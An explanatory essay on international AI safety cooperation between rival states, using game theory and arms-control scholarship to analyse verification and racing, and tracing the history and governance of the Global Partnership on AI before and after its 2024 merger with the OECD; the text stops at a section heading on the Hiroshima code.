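# International cooperation on AI safety between competing states: the Global Partnership on AI and the case for an agency like the IAEA

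## Why competing states might agree on AI safety, and what stops them

International cooperation on AI safety is governments' joint attempt to lower the risk of accidents and misuse from artificial intelligence. Some of these governments are rivals, so the subject has much in common with arms control. Some of this cooperation already takes place through the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that began work in 2020. In July 2024 it joined forces with the AI programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies. The most ambitious proposal would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted civilian nuclear technology and checked that states do not divert it to weapons.

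Most of the worry concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies make these models, and the leading two countries are the United States and China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary by source. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. A month later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind under American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).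 US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, though analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think it explains only part of China's progress.

The United States and China also both talk about the dangers of AI. Fear of catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Liang (2026) asked whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate at once without ending in "permanent confrontation". Each country sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

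Governments that want to cooperate can choose among commitments of very different strength. A safety norm is a shared expectation about how people should build, test or use AI, whether or not any law backs it. A technical standard is narrower and more exact. It might specify what counts as an AI incident and what a report of one must contain. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, but it may provide no way to detect a breach. An inspecting agency has staff with a right of access to particular sites, who check what states report. Much of the difficulty comes from inspection, because admitting inspectors gives a rival a new view of a state's laboratories, which signing a norm does not.

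### A game between two states

Suppose two states each choose either to rush the development of frontier AI or to be careful, which means testing models at length and holding them back when the tests go badly. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both rush, each gets 2. Rushing also risks a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 20, whichever state caused it. The probability of catastrophe is *q* if one state rushes and *r* if both do.

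| Outcome | Payoff | *q* = 0.04, *r* = 0.06 | *q* = 0.15, *r* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 3 each | 3 | 3 |
| One rushes: payoff to the rusher | 5 − 20*q* | 4.2 | 2 |
| One rushes: payoff to the careful state | 1 − 20*q* | 0.2 | −2 |
| Both Rush | 2 − 20*r* each | 0.8 | −1.6 |

With the lower risks, a state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Rushing yields 4.2 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 0.8 instead of 0.2 against a rushing one. Both states therefore rush and get 0.8 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

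With the higher risks, rushing against a careful rival brings only 2, so a state does best to be careful if its rival is. If the rival rushes, rushing is still the better reply (−1.6 against −2). This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who eat well if they all hold their posts around a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares the two games to explain why states that want the same outcome may still fail to reach it. Every hunter prefers the stag, and one leaves only because he suspects that another will.

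The two columns differ only in the risk of catastrophe. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at *q* = 0.1, where the payoff from rushing alone, 5 − 20*q*, equals the payoff of 3 from mutual restraint. A government that puts the chance of disaster from a lone rush at 4 percent will want to cheat on an agreement, and one that puts it at 15 percent will want to keep it, provided the other side does. Analysts who spoke to CBS News for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* treated distrust as the problem to solve. Reducing distrust would help in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma each side is right to distrust the other because both have reason to cheat.

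With these numbers, the stag hunt requires only modest trust. A state that gives probability *p* to the other being Careful expects 5*p* − 2 from care and 3.6*p* − 1.6 from rushing, so care is better once *p* passes 2/7, or about 29 percent. Cooperation is harder when the states disagree about the risk itself. If one government believes the left-hand column and the other the right-hand one, the first will rush regardless, and the second, knowing this, will rush too. Both governments therefore need to be persuaded of the danger. This is difficult because a country that has fallen behind gains from frightening the leading country into slowing down, and the leading country knows that.

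Jervis adds difficulties that a single round of a game leaves out. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a partner who is content today may not be tomorrow. How much a state would lose by being exploited also matters a great deal, since a state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued that the American margin of safety was large enough to wait, while its advocates thought that a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Officials also sometimes fail to consider the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the Persian–Afghan border, which listed Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but omitted the possibility that neither would build.

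In the low-risk game, a promise to be Careful needs enforcement because breaking it yields 4.2 instead of 3, a gain of 1.2. Suppose that a state caught cheating suffers a penalty worth 4, perhaps through lost trade or lost access to chips. If the chance of being caught is *d*, cheating changes the state's payoff by 1.2 − 4*d* on average, which is negative once *d* exceeds 0.3. Verification, meaning how one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, could therefore miss two violations in three and still deter cheating. The threshold depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must exceed 0.6, and with a penalty below 1.2, even certain detection would not deter cheating. The calculation also assumes that the penalty still hurts when it is imposed, which is doubtful if rushing has given the cheating state a decisive lead by then.

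### Relative gains, exposure and shallow promises

Realists in international relations argue that states care about how their gains compare with their rivals', not just about their own payoffs, as assumed so far. In their view, because no higher authority protects states, they will give up even large benefits that help a rival more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this point against scholars who thought that institutions could bring self-interested states to cooperate. The Open University's *Relative gains*, which applies the idea to the United States and China, quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz as saying that cooperation fails so long as each side "fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

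If a state cares only about the difference between its payoff and its rival's, rushing becomes the better choice at any level of risk. A lone rusher is 4 ahead whatever the value of *q*, because a catastrophe reduces both payoffs equally and leaves the difference unchanged. Few governments can be so indifferent to their own survival, but a weaker version of this concern is enough to undermine cooperation. If a state adds to its own payoff a quarter of its lead over the other, the lone rusher in the high-risk game gets 2 + 1 = 3, the same as from mutual care. Any greater weight on the lead turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

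Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two actors. But he showed that they matter much less when the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. This offers little reassurance about AI, since the contest at the frontier is mostly between two countries.

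The second obstacle comes from inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that arming is an expensive way for two states to reach an outcome they could have negotiated for nothing. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by allowing the other side to inspect it. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states so seldom allow inspections.

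In their model, state B can invest in arms, with some chance of success in each period. State A can attack, build up its own arms or offer B a better settlement in return for restraint. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring. Openness makes A more likely to notice B arming, but it may also reveal information that would help A in a conflict, such as B's weak points. An agreement therefore works only if monitoring catches cheating often enough that B prefers to comply, while revealing little enough that A prefers keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness (a detection chance of 0.3 in the game above), and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme works.

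The paper finds, surprisingly, that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, a violator could do no better than it would have done without an agreement, and both sides would save the cost of the race. On this account, the main impediment to arms control is the other information that inspections reveal.

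The conflict between the inspection needed to detect cheating and the inspection a state can safely allow depends partly on what is being limited. Plants that produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, are few, large and slow. A ban on turning that material into weapons would be far harder to inspect, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing, and looking for it could take inspectors into many military bases. The conflict also depends on the state, since closed societies have more to lose from inspections than open ones. Coe and Vaynman also observe that warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, because warships are large and easy to tell from civilian ships. Frontier AI is closer to cyber weapons in this respect, since the model that a state might want to restrict is also a commercial product.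 *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to curb the military use of a technology without giving up its civilian value.

The historical evidence is good, though some of it is less clear-cut. Coe and Vaynman argue that after the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even once it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it expected the United States to use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein's regime. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Together with the Cold War, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. The naval example is weaker than it looks, because historians cited in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke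 and Barsoom, 1996) found that Japan systematically broke the Washington Naval Treaty and that the United States missed most of the violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

Downs and his co-authors challenged a different claim, that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They did not dispute the compliance record, but objected that states choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that cutting rehearsals by 75 percent did no harm. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

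The *depth* of a treaty is how far it moves states off the course they would otherwise have taken. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying, so enforcing it takes heavier punishment. In the paper's worked example of two states cutting tariffs, two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The arms agreements of the 1970s between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow by this measure. The SALT interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at about the number each side already had or was building, and the SALT II treaty let missiles with multiple warheads increase by 40 percent.

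Those who think agreements can work without enforcement can point to the treaties that ended the Cold War, which made deep arms cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such deep agreements exist, but doubt that these are a fair test, because the political system of one party was collapsing. In trade, as commitments steadily deepened, members of the World Trade Organization also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. A good compliance record could be just as misleading in AI. If every leading company already tests its models before release, compliance with a norm requiring such tests will be excellent, but it will not show whether companies would comply with a norm that delayed them by six months.

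### The case for arms control between enemies

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic answer to such pessimism in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), where they argued that a state's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". They named three interests that enemies share: avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints the passage as the most widely used definition of the field. In their view, arms control is part of military strategy, and a government can pursue it without liking or trusting the other side. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, likewise finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

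This directly addresses the relative-gains argument. A catastrophe that strikes both countries gives neither a lead, and only a government that ignores absolute losses could disregard it. It also partly answers the complaint about shallow treaties. Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) remarks that arms control need not reduce the level of armament at all. A hotline that removes no missiles may do a great deal to stop an accident from escalating, and Downs and colleagues themselves accept that the Cold War hotline was valuable. A channel for Washington and Beijing to tell each other about AI incidents would be similarly modest. In the game, it would work by changing each side's beliefs about *q*.

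The exposure problem is the one that Schelling and Halperin's argument does not resolve. Donald Brennan, another early theorist, included it in his definition of arms control, which says that control should reduce the hazards of existing armament policy by more than the risk that the control measures introduce. Whether an inspection scheme passes that test depends on its details, even when the states have shared interests.

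### When knowing more makes a race worse

In the two-state game a country is either Careful or not, whereas competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

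When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each such win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *n* teams, the cut also adds a risk of ε/*n* in the cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. Disaster becomes more likely with more teams or more enmity, and less likely with a larger µ, because skill then counts for more than reducing safety.

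The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

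In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At high enmity, publishing everyone's capabilities is at least as dangerous as letting each team know only its own, but at lower enmity it can be safer.

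Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that real research groups were close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. That has changed, and newspapers now print estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI systems. If Armstrong's model is any guide, the leading developers will take less care over safety as that gap narrows.

The race model does not seem to show that inspection would backfire. In that model, the harmful information is about capability, and there are no agreements to keep or break. The detection threshold in the two-state game concerns conduct, meaning whether the other side is taking the care it promised. But an inspector who comes to check conduct may also learn about capability, which is another form of Coe and Vaynman's difficulty. Keeping capabilities secret has a drawback too, as Armstrong and colleagues note, because secrecy makes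 it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. They see more promise in reducing enmity and merging teams.

### Safety research that rivals could share

If exposure is the central problem, it makes sense to look for work that exposes little. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four areas of research with this in mind. One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Researchers in the United States and China, the two countries now leading in AI, already collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

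The paper considers four ways joint safety work could go wrong. It might advance AI capabilities in general, since some safety techniques also make models more useful. It might help a rival more than the state itself. It might leak other national secrets. Or it might give a hostile partner a chance for sabotage, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

Joint testing of models can give a rival useful knowledge. To find the worst a model can do, evaluators need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own systems. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattack may require knowledge of the defences it would face. Testing for false or biased output is much less sensitive. Shared infrastructure poses a different problem because it can be used for almost anything. A common computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a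 dangerous model, although software frameworks for running evaluations carry little risk of leaking secrets.

Cooperation appears easier in two areas. The first is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or criteria for judging companies' safety plans. These mostly record what all parties already know, but states and companies use standard-setting to favour their own industries. The second is research on ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Checking such claims adds little to anyone's knowledge of how to build a model. A partner could still sabotage the verification tools by hiding a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. One proposed safeguard is to develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders to find such flaws.

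These judgements rest on reasoning without measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperating, leaving the benefits of each area for later work. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so its view of what a rival would find too sensitive comes from one side. Bucknall and colleagues' preference for verification research is still sensible in light of Coe and Vaynman's model. Some proposed chip-based methods would confirm a claim about computing power without depending on the details of the hardware, so a state might not have to disclose those details. Detection could then improve without the usual loss of secrecy, but Bucknall and colleagues say development of such methods is only beginning.

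## The Global Partnership on AI as a separate body, 2018–2024

The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a June 2018 call by Canada and France for an international study group on AI. Under the plan, set out in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), officials and experts from science, industry and civil society would study where the technology was going and how it would affect people's lives, with support from a small permanent staff.

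By December the project was called the International Panel on AI and was modeled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarize climate science for governments. The Prime Minister of Canada published an ambitious mandate that month, under which the panel's analysis was supposed to "guide AI policy development". The French government's draft structure, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, would have had participating countries "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. That duty was mild, but GPAI's later rules contain nothing as strong.

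Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest in the panel by May 2019, according to the French government's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019). The founders hoped to launch it at that year's G7 summit in Biarritz but did not, and by January 2020 the United States was the only G7 country that had not joined.

### Why the United States held back, then joined

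American officials feared regulation and saw little need for another body. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED (2020) that the group "could be too heavy-handed". She also expected it to repeat the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O, the French digital minister, made his case to the Americans partly by pointing to China. He argued that western countries would need common rules if they did not want "a Chinese model", in which the state uses AI to control its population.

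When the United States joined GPAI in May 2020, it presented the body as a response to China but opposed letting it set rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that shared democratic principles would counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. He complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance. In the same interview, published by Manufacturing Business Technology as *US Joins International AI Panel*, he said American negotiators had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Bloomberg (2020) reported his view that Covid-19 had made fears about China more urgent, because Beijing was using software to give citizens colour-coded health scores and limit their movements.

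Rivalry with China therefore seems to be a better explanation for why the United States joined than for why the body was created. The Canadian and French statement of 2018 does not mention China. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) goes further than Kratsios did in public and says the United States joined to shape the new body from within and to build a coalition that would isolate China.

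The Brookings account is less reliable on the sequence of events. In that account, the name changed from "panel" to "partnership" because the United States joined and the Trump administration did not want a name that recalled the climate panel. But the Government of Canada (2019) was already using the new name in September 2019, eight months before the United States joined. Canada and France may have changed the name to persuade the United States to join.

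GPAI launched on 15 June 2020 with fifteen members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the members promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". They set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked GPAI's experts to look first at how AI could help with Covid-19.

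### What membership required

A government that wanted to join sent a letter of intent and endorsed the OECD's principles on AI, which cover human rights, democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), members then assessed the applicant's commitment to those values, its record of promoting responsible AI, and the AI expertise in its region. If anyone objected, admission needed a two-thirds vote.

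No rule excluded China by name. The principles need not have kept it out either, since China belongs to the G20, which had endorsed principles based on the same text in June 2019, as the OECD noted when GPAI launched. Winning the membership vote would have been harder, because ten members could block an applicant once GPAI had 29, and the United States had joined to counter China. *Two global AI initiatives merge* (Science|Business, 2024) describes China's involvement over the whole period as "little".

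Membership grew quickly at first. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined in November 2022, raising the total from 25 to 29, according to *Open Forum #29 GPAI* (2022), a session summary from the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The total was still 29 in mid-2024.

Members could also expel one another. A simple majority of the Steering Committee or the Executive Council could open a review of whether a member was upholding the shared values, and two-thirds of the ministers could then end its membership. An expelled state would have lost its seat at meetings and its say over projects, but could have reapplied. A government seems unlikely to give up an advantage in AI to avoid so small a penalty.

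### How a project got approved

For a body with a small budget, GPAI had a lot of machinery. The revised terms of November 2022 divided the work as follows.

| Organ | Who took part | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers from every member, once a year | Admitted members, approved the year's themes |
| Executive Council | Officials from every member, three times a year | Approved projects and budgets, appointed experts |
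| Steering Committee | Six government representatives and six experts | Drew up the work plan |
| Expert working groups | Appointed experts in the four subjects | Proposed projects and carried them out |
| Expert support centres | Staff in Montreal and Paris, later also Tokyo | Ran the experts' meetings, handled project money |
| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Served the two councils and the Steering Committee |

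Each year the country next in line to chair GPAI proposed themes, drawing on suggestions from the experts, and the ministers approved them. The working groups then proposed projects, which the Steering Committee assembled into a work plan. If anyone objected, the plan needed eight of the committee's twelve votes, so neither the governments nor the experts could pass a plan alone. The Executive Council made the final decision.

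Once a project was approved, its working group chose at least three experts to lead it. The Montreal centre gave practical support to projects on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre supported those on the other two subjects. Governments could comment on drafts, but the project leads alone approved the final text, and every report carried a disclaimer showing whose views it expressed. The ministers then only had to welcome and discuss the report, though they could issue recommendations based on it when they thought this appropriate.

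The experts worked without pay. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) puts their number at 100 to 150 and the time requested of each at six to eight hours a month. By 2023 there were 150 experts: 56 percent came from science, 21 percent from industry, 8 percent from civil society and 2 percent from trade unions. If all of them gave the hours requested, GPAI had the equivalent of six to eight full-time researchers, spread that year over 18 projects.

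### Who paid

GPAI's funding came through separate channels. Members were supposed to fund the secretariat in equal shares, though contributions were formally voluntary. By 2024 each share was €54,000 a year, according to a concept note on GPAI's future with the OECD (GPAI, 2024). If all 29 members paid, the total was about €1.6 million a year.

The centres depended on their own governments for funding. Canada promised the Montreal centre up to C$10 million over five years and Quebec added C$5 million, together about €2 million a year. A single centre may have had more to spend than the secretariat that served all the members. The final federal sum seems to have been somewhat lower than promised. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database records C$8.8 million, for July 2020 to September 2025, to help establish an international AI organisation in Montreal. The entry does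 not name the organisation, but it is probably the centre.

Canada and France also supplied the basic budget for projects. In GPAI's *Ministerial Declaration* of November 2022, the ministers asked members to contribute more to the secretariat and to a proposed common fund for projects. Almost a year later, the head of the secretariat, Alan Paic, still described the fund as a future plan, according to the rough transcript of IGF's *Open Forum #111 GPAI* (2023). At the same session Japan proposed a third centre in Tokyo, and by June 2024 the centre was part of GPAI and Japan was funding it.

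### What the projects produced

The project with the best claim to have influenced governments dealt with social media. It led Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues to propose, in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, a law that would require developers to supply a way of detecting a foundation model's output before releasing the model to the public. Foundation models are the general-purpose systems that produce text or images. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

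Paic told the forum in October 2023 that some countries had taken the idea into their legislation, but he did not name them. A month later Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts, wrote in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) that GPAI's work had entered "Executive Orders and AI directives", also without naming any. The obvious candidates are President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 and the EU's AI Act. Knott discussed their provisions on the subject in *Detecting AI-generated content*.

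The AI Act now comes close to the proposal. Since 2 August 2026 it has required providers of generative systems to mark their output and make it detectable, with a grace period until 2 December for older systems, as Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2026) explains. GPAI plausibly had some influence, since the EU was a member and Martinez said that experts had presented the proposal at the European Parliament. But many people wanted marking and detection in 2023, so the resemblance does not show that European lawmakers got the idea from GPAI.

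Another project tried to help small businesses adopt AI. Martinez told the forum that it had launched a trial version of a guide in Singapore, Germany and Poland, where companies could look up which AI tools suited their problems. She gave no figures for its use, and because the guide was meant for companies, it is weak evidence of whether governments found GPAI's work useful.

A project on intellectual property worked towards standard contract terms for sharing data and AI models, which could save lawyers a lot of time. Its experts held workshops with the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and with Duke University in the United States, and planned an "incubator" for 2024. At the end of 2023 the project was still bringing market participants into the drafting, and Martinez's report mentions no government that had used the results.

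GPAI turned to frontier AI only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. American representatives asked for a quick analysis of what generative AI would change, and in May 2023 the experts held an online town hall to answer members' questions. The G7 then asked GPAI for practical projects to support its work on advanced AI. In September about 80 people from 18 countries met in Montreal and came up with 44 ideas. The organisers cancelled a planned session on climate change, one of the four priorities members had set, because too few people signed up.

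The 2024 work plan listed 25 projects, 12 of them new. Only two project titles mentioned safety. One project would study the safety and assurance of generative AI, and the other would audit how developers comply with safety codes of conduct. Most of the rest were on topics such as factory workers' AI skills, farming, public data and gender balance.

### Testing the Brookings diagnosis

Brookings attributes GPAI's troubles to its structure, its unstable budget and its unclear mission. On structure, it argues that the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. This does not fit the 2022 rules, which gave every member a vote on projects and budgets in the Executive Council and made it the centres' job to provide "operational and administrative assistance". Brookings also writes that even the OECD had no clear channel for contributing,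 but GPAI's terms invited it to take part in every working group and gave it a permanent observer's seat.

Funding helps explain the complaint. Canada and France paid for the basic project budget and the centres that administered it. The plan for 2024 invited members to "adopt" new proposals because these needed more money than the two founders provided. A member could vote for a project and then find that nobody was paying for it. Funding other members' projects was also difficult because, as Brookings points out, it is nearly impossible for a government to give money to another government's centre. Opening its own centre, as Japan decided to do, was perhaps the simplest way for a third country to gain more say.

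The evidence on the budget is stronger. According to Brookings, the founders attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. The ministers' appeal of 2022, the long delay over the common fund and the difficulty over hosting the secretariat also suggest that the budget was a problem. The OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a replacement. They extended the agreement by six months, and in March 2024 chose to join the OECD's AI work instead of moving the secretariat elsewhere.

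Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Members' fees for GPAI's secretariat came to about a quarter or a third of that. The comparison is a little unfair because it leaves out the centres, and the one in Montreal had a five-year funding commitment. Still, the secretariat, which was the part of GPAI that belonged to all its members, had the least secure funding.

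The criticism of GPAI's mission is the most convincing. Brookings reports that experts joined expecting to help make policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that GPAI should only help put policy into practice. The 2018 mandate included guiding policy, but the 2022 terms had GPAI focus on applications "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Yet GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022 has a chapter of recommendations to member governments, and GPAI's best-known proposal was for a new law. India, which was about to take the chair, wanted GPAI to become for AI standards what the World Health Organization is for health. It is hard to see how one small body could have satisfied India, the experts and the American negotiators of 2020.

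Brookings also blames the confusion for "a dearth of useful outputs". GPAI produced many outputs, with 18 projects in 2023 alone, but it is harder to judge whether they were useful. The claims of influence come mainly from GPAI's own officers and lack the names of laws or agencies needed to check them.

### The case for a research club, and its limits

GPAI was built for applied research, so its defenders can fairly object to judging it as a failed regulator. Its terms ruled out setting norms, and its founders never planned inspections. It gave governments access to specialists they might not otherwise have met. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who later co-chaired the Steering Committee, told the forum in 2023 that India got "a lot of insight" from the experts and the centres. GPAI also brought Argentina, Brazil and Senegal into discussions that had begun among rich democracies, and Brookings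 calls this growth GPAI's most demonstrable success.

The modest mandate was also a condition of American membership. Kratsios presented the limits on GPAI's powers as a win for his negotiators, so a stronger body might well have launched without the country that leads in frontier AI. GPAI required even less of its members than the shallow arms treaties that Downs and colleagues described. Joining created no "legally binding rights or obligations", so members had almost no specific commitments to breach.

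This defence answers the complaint that GPAI did not regulate. It is weaker as a defence of GPAI as a research organisation, because someone should have used its applied research. The detection proposal may well have met that standard, and the business guide had at least reached the trial stage, but this is little to show for four years of work by well over a hundred experts.

GPAI's limits matter more to the problem of rivals and frontier AI than what it could do. It could not make binding rules or require a company to open a model, a training record or a data centre to anyone. Its industry experts took part as individuals, so they could not commit their employers. Its terms also excluded national defence, where mistrust between rivals is likely to be greatest. China was not a member, so GPAI could do little to change what the American and Chinese governments believed about each other.

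The planned audit of developers' safety codes was the closest GPAI came to checking anyone's conduct. At the end of 2023 it was still a proposal that needed a government to adopt and fund it.

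## The Global Partnership on AI inside the OECD since July 2024

The merger with the OECD solved GPAI's budget problem mainly by ending its separate budget. Under GPAI's concept note, which its Executive Council approved on 26 June 2024, the OECD's core funds pay for the secretariat. Only members outside the OECD owe a fee, initially €20,000 a year. There were eight such members in 2026, so their fees total €160,000, about a tenth of what the old secretariat would have received if every member had paid.

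The new partnership began with 44 countries, the OECD (2024) announced at a summit in New Delhi. These were the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The increase in membership came entirely from OECD countries that had not previously joined GPAI. All members have an "equal footing" in debates, decisions and their nationals' eligibility for secretariat jobs. They are least equal on money, because the GPAI budget they approve is also part of the OECD's overall budget.

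| | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New members | Two-thirds vote if anyone objected | Consensus of all members |
| Work programme | Steering Committee proposed, Executive Council approved | Steering Group proposes, Plenary of all members approves |
| Reports | Project leads approved the text | Plenary approves the text by consensus |
| Ministers | Approved themes, admitted members | Set broad direction, endorse the Plenary's decisions |
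| Expert centres | Supported the working groups | Sit on the Steering Group, observe the Plenary |

Consensus gives every member government a veto. GPAI's proposed law on detecting AI-generated content needed only its project leads' approval, but today any member, including the United States, could block it from carrying the GPAI name. Experts can still publish outside the official programme under an "affiliated" brand after giving members three weeks to comment, but GPAI's budget does not pay for this work.

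The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo still operate with funding from their own governments, and they can propose practical projects and run trials. GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network merged into a single community, which now has more than 500 people, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Governments now hear from the experts regularly, but the experts have less freedom to speak in GPAI's name.

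### The principles that members share

The conditions for joining GPAI have changed little, except that a new member must now adhere to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) itself. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and five policies for governments. It is not a treaty, and its principles are written as things people "should" do.

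Under the principle on safety, AI systems should pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. In May 2024 the OECD's ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is sensible for frontier AI, but it applies only "as appropriate". The principle sets no test or threshold, so a developer can decide for itself which risks are reasonable.

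The OECD reviews what governments do with the Recommendation. Its Digital Policy Committee reported in 2024 that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy. The same committee had proposed the Recommendation, so the review was not independent.

Membership decisions suggest that governments read the values loosely. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in February 2026 although the Recommendation calls for respect for democratic values. Such a loose reading would not necessarily exclude China, but under the consensus rule the United States alone could now block it from joining.

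### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

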